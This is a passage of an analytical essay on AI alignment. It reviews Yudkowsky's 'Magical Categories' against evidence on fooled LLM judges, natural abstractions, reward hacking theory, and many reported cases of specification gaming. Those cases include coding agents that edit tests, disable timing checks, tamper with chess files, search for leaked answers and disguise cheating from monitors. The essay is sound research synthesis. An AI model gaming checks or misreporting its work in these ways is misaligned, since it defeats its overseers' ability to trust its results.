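| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to check answers | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| The same, with extra training on empty responses | 0.90 | 0.1% |

On average, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4 per cent of the empty responses and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6 per cent. The rates for some combinations of response and question set were far higher, reaching 53.6 per cent for GPT-4o.

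GPT-4o agreed with people as well as the specially trained judge in the last row did, but it accepted well over a hundred times as many empty responses. A test on ordinary answers would not have revealed this difference. One would expect this from Yudkowsky's argument, because few ordinary answers separate "matches the correct answer" from "looks like the beginning of a good answer".

Greater size did not protect the judges either. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was fooled about five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter one. Prompting the judges to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote of five attempts, lowered the larger model's error rate to 50.9 per cent but raised the smaller one's to 40.4 per cent.

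The last two rows of the table are more encouraging for people who hope to teach categories by example. Ordinary training in checking answers removed most of the errors. For the final judge, the researchers added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence and labelled them as wrong. None of these was among the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But ten fixed responses are an easier test than a model that keeps searching for responses the judge will accept. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

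### The face with a nose

All this evidence concerns systems that classify things or act, but systems that generate things have a much better record. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of weaknesses in the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, Grace (2022) pointed to networks that generate pictures of human faces.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, responded to Yudkowsky's claim that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of repetition, could ruin the future. She observed that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet image generators don't leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected faces from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist. None of them was missing anything, though she admitted that she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

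Grace suspected that Yudkowsky's warning suited a plan in which people write down human values from memory, which seemed more likely in 2009 than it does now. Someone doing this might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes small errors throughout instead of omitting whole components, and more data makes the errors smaller. Grace also asked what set of values could be close enough to ours to survive a lot of training but still lead to disaster, and said she couldn't describe one.

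Grace did not think this settled the matter. She acknowledged that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Her argument concerns systems that avoid this problem.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, replied that the proper test is the picture a network rates as most face-like. He thought a powerful AI would look for the outcome that scored highest by its own standard, rather than produce a typical good one. If the most face-like picture were grotesque, ordinary-looking faces would offer little reassurance.

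Jacob Cannell, who writes about neural networks and the brain, answered that nobody uses image generators like this. Developers train them to produce pictures that resemble the training examples, and running a larger generator for longer gives more convincing faces instead of stranger ones. People can make a horrifying image by maximizing a classifier's score, but they usually only do so on purpose.

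Grace's website used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other. Soares's test is about something like the discriminator, while Grace's evidence is about the generator, so they can both be right.

### Typical cases and highest scores

An invented example shows why the two parts can behave so differently. Suppose an AI has learned to score garden designs out of 10, and its scores are accurate except for one design in a million. That design is a car park, and the AI gives it 100. The AI looks at some number of random designs and builds the one with the highest score.

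| Designs the AI considers | Chance that it builds a car park |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% |

The scoring rule is equally accurate in every row. An AI that builds the first design it thinks of will almost never encounter the error, while one that searches ten million designs will almost certainly find it and prefer it to every real garden. The algorithm Nguyen and colleagues used builds on its best results so far, so it can find a rare error after examining far fewer cases than random search would.

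Sampling typical cases avoids most such errors because it stays close to the training data, where the scoring rule is reliable. Developers can also combine the two methods by letting a generator propose plausible designs and using the score to steer it towards better ones. Cannell mentioned planning systems that work this way, and noted that giving the score more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. The designer therefore has to choose how much influence to give the score.

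Soares's side replied, reasonably, that the most useful plans may not be typical. An AI asked to cure a disease that nobody has cured may need a plan unlike those researchers have already tried. One of Cannell's critics predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce ugly faces, however skilfully someone steered it. Cannell answered that people make unusual plans, and that an AI could learn from its own results as it moved into unfamiliar territory. This seems possible, but whatever judged those results would also be in unfamiliar territory.

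Faces are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can see at a glance when a face has no nose, and a bad picture does no harm, so developers can correct mistakes as they appear. People often can't tell whether a complicated plan will turn out well, and they may not be able to try again if it fails. An error rate of one in a million, though excellent for a website, could be unacceptable for a system that made irreversible decisions.

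Soares's test can produce better results. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. When they altered images to raise its score for a category, such as dogs, the results often looked like members of that category. They limited how far each image could differ from its starting point, so they did not search all possible images for the highest score. Still, the results suggest that the nonsense images of 2014 were partly due to how researchers trained networks at the time, rather than an inevitable result of learning from examples.

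Grace's comparison successfully counters the idea that a learner will overlook an important part of a complicated concept, but it doesn't show that anyone could safely give a powerful optimiser the learned concept as a target. Whether that matters depends on how future AIs make plans. A language model that imitates its training text is closer to Grace's generator, while one trained hard for a high score is closer to Soares's search.

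### Do different learners find the same concepts?

Some researchers are more optimistic about learned categories because they think the world favours certain concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything the gas will do to them from its temperature, pressure and volume, because the details of each molecule's motion quickly stop mattering. Wentworth proposed that much of the world can be summarised in this way, that human concepts are often such summaries, and that many kinds of learner would arrive at the same ones.

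"Tree" is a plausible example. An observer who knows that something is a tree can predict things about its leaves, roots, growth and likely position next year. The concept is therefore useful to any learner that has to predict these things, even if its goals have nothing to do with trees. If the hypothesis is right, few useful learners would adopt the many strange concepts that also fit the examples, so those concepts are much less of a threat.

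The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who compared which items different networks represent as similar. For example, a vision network might represent pictures of oaks and elms as similar, and a language model might do the same for captions about oaks and elms, even though one was trained only on pictures and the other only on text. Huh and colleagues found that the similarities in more capable language models matched those in vision networks more closely, and they suggested that all such networks were converging on a shared model of reality.

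The agreement was far from complete. The highest scores between language and vision networks were about 0.16, on a scale where 1 would mean that two networks always gave the same neighbours. Chance would have given about 0.01, so the networks clearly shared something. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or reflected important differences.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's internal representations into another's without any examples of the same text in both, which would hardly be possible if the two models organised language in unrelated ways. In 2026, however, Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, the same items still tended to be close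 neighbours in different networks, but most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared.

Agreement between networks also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Nguyen and colleagues found that some images evolved to fool one network also fooled another with a different design, with both giving at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The networks had independently learned some of the same features, but those features were not enough to make something a baseball or a digit. Such shared mistakes are especially likely when learners have trained on the same data.

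### From "tree" to "good"

If learners do converge on "face" and "tree", they might also converge on "good". Kindness, honesty and fairness often occur together in human life, much as leaves and roots do, and a model has to learn what people praise and condemn in order to predict human writing. Emergent misalignment is indirect evidence that language models form a broad concept of good and bad. Models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, which is easier to explain if they already represented many sorts of bad behaviour as related.

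Yudkowsky argued that the boundaries of unnatural categories depend on what people care about, and "good" is the clearest case. "Tree", by contrast, is a useful concept for almost any learner because of what trees do. A visitor from another planet would need it to predict forest fires. The visitor would also need to know what humans call good in order to predict human behavior, but would have no reason to use it as a standard for anything else.

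Human disagreement supports the same conclusion. People have similar brains and often similar upbringings. They agree almost perfectly about which things are trees, and they agree that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But they disagree about whether a universe of blissful brains would be a triumph or a waste, and learning more about those brains doesn't seem to settle it. If human learners don't converge on such cases, convergence among networks would need some other explanation, such as training on the same text.

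The evidence on representations is therefore most reassuring about familiar cases, in which the things people value occur together and nearly everyone gives the same verdict. It is much less reassuring about cases in which some of those things occur without the others, and a powerful optimiser could create many such cases. Agreement between models would be more impressive if they had learned from very different human traditions, and if the outcomes that one model scored highest also got high scores from the other models and approval from people.

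## Specification gaming before and after 2008

The smile detector in *Magical Categories* recognised every smile correctly and still ruined the outcome, because smiles were only a proxy for happiness. Programs far simpler than a superintelligence had been exploiting their proxies for decades before Yudkowsky wrote, and AI coding agents now do it so often that researchers rank them by how much they cheat.

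### When can an agent game its proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave an exact answer. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. In symbols, there must be two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

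where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching to the second policy raises the proxy score but halves the true one, so this proxy is hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is better. It ignores the kitchen, but any two rooms include at least one that it counts, so a plan that cleans fewer rooms never scores higher than one that cleans more.

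That holds only while the robot follows the same plan every day. Suppose one robot cleans the attic daily, and another cleans the kitchen daily and the attic every other day. The improved proxy gives the first robot 1 point a day and the second 0.5, but the owner gets 1 point a day from the first and 1.5 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy has the same problem. If an agent can choose any policy, including partly random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score.

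The reason is geometric. An agent's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If policies are points on a map, those with equal proxy scores lie along straight lines, and so do those with equal true scores. Where the two sets of lines cross, moving in some direction always raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. This is still the case among policies that score close to the maximum, because the lines cross there too. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

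Skalse and colleagues conceded that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never produce a policy close to either one. A robot that learns to wash dishes misses the chance to solve climate change, but nobody would call that a flaw in its reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) called the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argued that a definition should specify how far the true reward must fall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a version of the definition in which the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as current practice. The proxy is then hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

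The farm whose AI raised the harvest at the river's expense shows how the two definitions differ. The farmer started with 48 points. When the river could not fall below 7, the AI kept raising the harvest after the farmer's score had peaked at 60, and stopped with the score at 54. The proxy is hackable under the strict definition because the last part of the increase made the farmer worse off. With the starting farm as the reference, the later definition does not count it as hackable, since 54 is more than 48. The later definition is closer to what most users would complain about.

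### A standard for anticipation

If an agent can in principle game almost any proxy, a forecast that some AI will game some proxy is very unlikely to be wrong. A 2008 essay should get credit for anticipating specification gaming only if it predicted a particular kind of failure, explained what would cause it, and added to what people already knew.

Yudkowsky warned that an AI rewarded for smiles would behave well only while it was weak. This describes both a failure and a cause. Whether the warning added anything new depends on what researchers had already seen.

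### Loopholes that programs found before 2008

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and rated each one by its contribution to useful discoveries. One new rule quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found this kind of trick hard to prevent. Yudkowsky discussed Eurisko in his debate with Hanson later in 2008.

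In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks and selected them for speed. A tall creature can reach a high speed by falling over, so Sims let each one collapse and settle before measuring its speed. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug in the simulated physics that supplied free energy.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a distant goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but at first did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. Suppose each metre of approach earned one point, the goal was 1,000 metres away, and the circle was 60 metres across. Riding straight to the goal would earn 1,000 points. Each lap of the circle would take the rider about 60 metres towards the goal and 60 metres back, earning about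 60 points, so 17 laps would earn about 1,020 and the rider could keep circling for more.

If the agent gained a point for each metre of progress and lost a point for each metre of retreat, a full lap would earn nothing. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that bonuses like these, which depend only on changes in a fixed measure of progress, do not alter which policy is best. Their work explained one type of specification gaming and showed how to prevent it, nine years before *Magical Categories*.

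Skalse and colleagues mention further precedents. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was supposed to generate its own. A newspaper reported in 2001 that universities were rejecting their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their rankings. The economist Charles Goodhart had described the general problem with targets in 1975.

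So specialists already knew in 2008 that optimisers exploit loopholes. The general claim may have been new to many of Yudkowsky's readers, since much of the evidence was hard to find. When Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected such stories from people who study digital evolution, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), they knew of no earlier published collection. Researchers had usually fixed the bug, changed the experiment, and shared the story only in conversation. Bringing the claim to a wider audience was useful, but Yudkowsky can't be credited with anticipating what specialists had already observed.

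The early cases gave little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's claim that a flaw might stay hidden until a system became more capable.

### The boat that never finished

The best-known example appeared in 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and Clark and Amodei had assumed a high score would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

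Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind popularised the term "specification gaming" with a list of such cases, which they described in a 2020 post. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites three of them: the boat, a simulated body that used a physics bug to slide along instead of walking, and a claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought the claw had grasped it.

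These collections prove that gaming happens in many kinds of system, but they can't show how often, because people don't submit cases where the agent did what was intended. The boat-racing example also has little bearing on Yudkowsky's claim about weak systems, because the designers could see the failure as soon as they watched the agent play.

### Bigger networks and worse traffic

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provided experimental evidence that the stories could not. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, then measured how well each network met the true objective. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

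For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size.

One of the sudden drops happened on a motorway with a slip road. The network controlled some of the cars, and the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks avoided this slowdown by keeping their cars stopped on the slip road.

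An example with invented numbers shows how making a car wait to merge can raise the average speed but lengthen the average journey. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway, one more wants to join, and each has 3 kilometres to travel. If the car merges, all 21 drive at 27 metres a second and take 111 seconds. If it waits, the other 20 drive at 30 metres a second and take 100 seconds. The average speed of all 21 cars while it stands still is 28.6 metres a second, so waiting scores better on the proxy. But if the car waits ten minutes and then takes 100 seconds to drive the distance, the average journey time rises to 129 seconds.

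This resembles the failure Yudkowsky described. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and had no reason to suspect a flaw in the reward. Increasing capability in other ways sometimes had a similar effect. In the Atari game, further training on one flawed proxy raised the true reward at first and later lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

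Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the objective would not have been enough. In most of the cases, the two were still positively correlated after training, even where the true reward had fallen. Pan and colleagues also tested several automatic detectors that compared each new network's behaviour with a trusted network's, but every detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

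Yudkowsky's 2008 example only partly matches the traffic case, though. His happiness machine changes its behaviour because it gains a new option, such as brain surgery. A small traffic network could already stop a car, but only the larger one could discover that stopping increased its reward. His conclusion about testing holds in both cases, but his explanation covers only the happiness machine.

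Four of the nine proxies caused no loss as networks grew, and two of the five failures are debatable. The larger COVID network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because acting before the public could see a problem would be unpopular. The larger insulin network reduced the patient's medical risk at a higher financial cost, which is worse only for someone who cares more about cost than risk. The traffic results are much stronger evidence of failure.

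### Coding agents and their tests

Developers train many coding agents by rewarding them when their code passes a set of tests. Passing tests is a proxy for working code, and an agent with access to the files can sometimes change the tests.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes specification gaming by OpenAI's o3. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, asked o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timing check, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

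METR found gaming in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks in which the model could read the whole scoring function, and on one of these tasks it eventually occurred in every run. METR's scores had no effect on o3's training, so METR inferred that the model had learned to cheat during training on similar tasks.

After o3 planned to cheat on the graphics task, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably answered that its conduct was fine. The agent controlling the boat in *CoastRunners* had no concept of a race, so it could not have answered such a question. Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented that task as help for scientists, with real consequences,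 o3 still gamed it in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thought the story might have looked contrived to the model.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game without being prompted to, for example by overwriting the file that stored the board position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. However, a model told to win and given a command line might take the task for a puzzle in which tampering is allowed.

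Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of that ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For instance, if a function should return 4, a test might require 5. They told agents to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong. An agent can pass only by breaking its instructions, so an honest agent scores zero.

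GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of these tasks, which involved large projects with many files, but only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained puzzles with the same kind of contradiction. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others left the tests alone but returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or had a function count its calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

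Simple precautions greatly reduced cheating in some settings. On short puzzles with openly contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. On the large projects it cut the rate only from 66 to 54 per cent, but letting the agent flag the task for a person lowered it further to 9 per cent. That option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. METR's poor results with instructions therefore do not generalise. An instruction probably works better if it tells the agent what to do instead of cheating.

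### Does training for a high score cause it?

Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in so many ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first, mainly through reinforcement learning on problems that require reasoning. Some of the eight test settings didn't involve code. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by sending the rating link only to friendly customers.

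The second model in every pair gamed its instructions more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The increase averaged 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. We would expect this difference if training on mathematics and code had taught the models to game instructions. Part of the increase reflects the later models' greater skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough through the harder tasks to cheat.

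*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told four models about loopholes in a coding environment and then trained them there by reinforcement learning. All four began to use the loopholes during training. Prohibiting the practice delayed and reduced it but didn't stop it, and the models' written reasoning then often hid or disguised what they were doing. Since the researchers had described the loopholes, the experiment doesn't show how often models would find them unaided.

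Both studies support the mechanism behind Yudkowsky's warnings, which is that optimizing for a score strengthens whatever raises it. When the score comes from people's ratings, this can include flattery.

### When cheating is easier than the task

In Yudkowsky's examples, such as brain surgery, the unwanted method takes more skill than the intended one. In programming, cheating is often easier, since editing a test takes less skill than fixing the bug. A programming agent therefore has the most reason to cheat when it is too weak to do its task.

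*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It suggests that later training suppresses cheating only when models can solve the task honestly.

In the preprint *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), Gui tested models including Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on 20 hard problems from large software projects. Gui had removed every copy of the answers and blocked the network, so cheating could not succeed. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, first in the project's stored history and then across the rest of the machine. The searches were concentrated on the hardest problems and usually began after an honest attempt had stalled.

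Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. This is plausible because it would explain why they searched for answers that weren't there, but the experiment did not examine their training. Gui also selected problems hard enough to provoke cheating, and some of the actions counted, such as listing installed software, can be ordinary troubleshooting.

Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the rate of gaming. If an agent cheats whenever it fails, and it can solve 60 tasks out of 100, it cheats on 40. A better version that solves 90 cheats on only 10. But a still better version may cheat on all 100 if it finds an exploit that is quicker than honest work. Yudkowsky's warning about weak systems applies to that last step, which the earlier fall in cheating would make harder to foresee.

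The record so far is mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. MIRI also reports conflicting results on how often models cheat, but finds that their methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

### Scores that depend on how one treats cheating

Gaming has also made it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

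| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It usually counts cheating as failure, but that may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated removes most of the evidence about long tasks.

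In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of cybersecurity runs by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thought that training methods mattered more. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes how one model, given an unsolvable task that AISI had misconfigured, ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

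A far more serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) investigated it with METR and reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to make a test's scorer accept their cheating.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measures cheating by AI models with CheatBench, a test that places bait, such as a finished solution, where the model will find it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported the first results, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* includes figures for newer models. The security company Gray Swan has since published a separate ranking based on 25 scenarios, which Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* summarises.

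| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| CheatBench, September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, 48.2% | Grok 4.6, 81.5% |
| CheatBench, with newer models | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok, 78% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

The rows measure different things. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11 per cent on CheatBench and 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's scenarios. CheatBench doesn't explicitly forbid the bait, which helps explain its high rates, whereas AISI's tasks had clear rules. Rates also vary with the type of work. On CheatBench, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of certain game tasks and in all the knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports.

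Gaming rates vary widely within Gray Swan's ranking, however. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that models from those two companies took the first seven places. If the lowest figures are right, developers can make gaming rare, at least in scenarios like these, which is a better result than Yudkowsky's essays would lead one to expect. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 are also recent models, and their higher rates suggest that the problem does not disappear as models improve.

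A low measured rate of cheating can also mean that a model has learned to cheat undetected. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse conduct. It said a model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more. In 2025, METR had warned developers against simply penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because this rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the scoring function.

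## Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Many readers of Yudkowsky's essays have objected that an AI able to cover the galaxy with smiley-faces would have to be extremely intelligent, and so would know that nobody wanted that. OpenAI's o3 admitted to METR that its plan to cheat went against the user's intention, which suggests that knowing what people want may not be enough to make an AI do it. But "knowing what people want" can mean several things, and the argument has lasted twenty years partly because people on both sides confuse these meanings.

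Suppose a town uses an AI to help plan its park, where an old oak stands on the best site for a café. The AI might have any of these abilities:

- **Predicting:** it can forecast how residents will answer a survey about felling the oak.
- **Stating:** when the mayor asks whether felling the oak would be wrong, it gives the answer most residents would give.
- **Scoring:** it gives every possible plan a number, and when another program searches millions of plans for the highest number, the winner is still a plan that residents like.
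- **Being moved:** when it runs the park itself, it leaves the oak standing even if felling it would improve the figures it reports to the council.

A swindler can predict people's judgements very well and say that swindling is wrong, but still swindle them. Similarly, an AI that answers the mayor's questions well can still score plans badly, because a search can find the rare plans that it misjudges.

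### Too intelligent to make the mistake

Hibbard made the objection in 2006, when he accused Yudkowsky of "obvious contradictory assumptions" for imagining an AI that could control the galaxy but not recognise a smiley-face. He pointed out that existing systems could already identify particular people in surveillance video.

In Hibbard's 2001 plan, the assumptions are compatible because they describe different parts of the machine. The machine can become brilliant while its hard-wired recogniser stays the same, just as a brilliant employee may work for a bonus set by a crude formula.

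Shane Legg's comment under Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* avoided this problem. He wrote that a machine that could form reliable abstractions was "not that stupid" and would not confuse smiles with happiness by accident, but he did not rule out a machine whose goal was smiling faces.

Yudkowsky replied that this counted against Hibbard's plan, because a machine that is rewarded for smiles and can tell them from happiness will go on pursuing smiles. He also doubted that deep understanding picks out one correct category. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and something people buy, and a machine could learn all this without learning which category its trainers had in mind.

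### Loosemore's checking code

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore tried to prove that such disasters are incoherent. The title refers to a machine that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

Loosemore suggested adding "checking code" that compares the machine's motives with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that had to check before acting would rewire the programmers without checking first.

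How the approval check is written determines whether it stops the AI from rewiring the programmers to say yes. The rule "do nothing until the programmers say yes" forbids the rewiring, whereas the goal "get as many yeses as possible" encourages it. Yudkowsky's warning applies to the goal. The rule's weakness is that someone has to define "do nothing". The AI must at least talk to the programmers, and a persuasive conversation can change their minds too.

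Loosemore's main argument concerned machines that treat their own conclusions as beyond question, which he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to stop a search early. If the programmers tell it that the drip plan came from a design error and it answers "I don't care", it is treating a conclusion as certain while knowing that its conclusions are fallible. Loosemore thought that the machine would notice this contradiction and redesign itself, so even the worst design would end up safe. In his LessWrong post *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that it would become "(probably) safer".

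A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that Yudkowsky's imaginary AI doesn't need to be certain of anything. It correctly concludes from what the programmers say that they now consider its goal a mistake, but it carries on because nothing in its design makes it pursue what they intended.

This answers Loosemore's main argument. The protests are good evidence of what the programmers meant, but not that the drip will fail to produce what the machine's code defines as pleasure. MIRI's technical agenda gave a human parallel. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it led to children don't decide that contraception is wrong.

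Loosemore's ideas about design have held up better. He contrasted machines that reason from explicit goal statements with "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many small parts adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. He noted that nobody had built a machine of human-level intelligence from goal statements, while about seven billion people were already working swarm relaxation systems. Today's language models are also closer to this design, since their code contains no explicit statement of their goals.

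Loosemore expected such a system to be safer because it doesn't depend on a single goal statement. If nine considerations each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and they fail independently, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.09 per cent. But if all nine depend on the same data, an error in that data can make them all fail together, and the chance is 10 per cent again. Some of the seven billion people he offers as examples have also done terrible things while fully understanding that their victims objected.

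### The seed and the superintelligence

In his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand the wish "fulfil my values", perhaps better than the person who made it, but objected that this understanding would come too late.

Bensinger assumed that programmers would write a "seed", a limited AI that improves itself until it becomes a superintelligence. They would have to give the seed its goal while it was still too limited to understand what they meant. They could tell it to become friendly once it knew what friendliness is, but that instruction would also be part of the seed's code. The seed would therefore need a criterion for recognising friendliness, and the programmers don't know how to write one.

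He also expected skill at programming to improve faster than skill at ethics. A seed can easily test whether a change makes it run faster, but it has no comparable test for whether its answer to a moral dilemma has improved.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, a reader argued that an AI able to talk its way out of confinement would have to understand subtle human concepts, and that people could safely confine one that didn't. Bensinger's seed is meant to escape this dilemma, since it might program well enough to build a dangerous successor without understanding people well. The reader also asked why an AI's morality couldn't improve along with everything else, since most people become decent without a formal theory of ethics. Bensinger answered that changing goals are harder to predict, and that nobody knew how to make them change in the right direction.

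Language models have undermined his assumption about timing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about wishes described the old problem as a paradox, in which an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but an AI able to understand them seemed likely to be lethal if it didn't care. Language models came to understand a great deal about human values while developers could still retrain the models. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a reader's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

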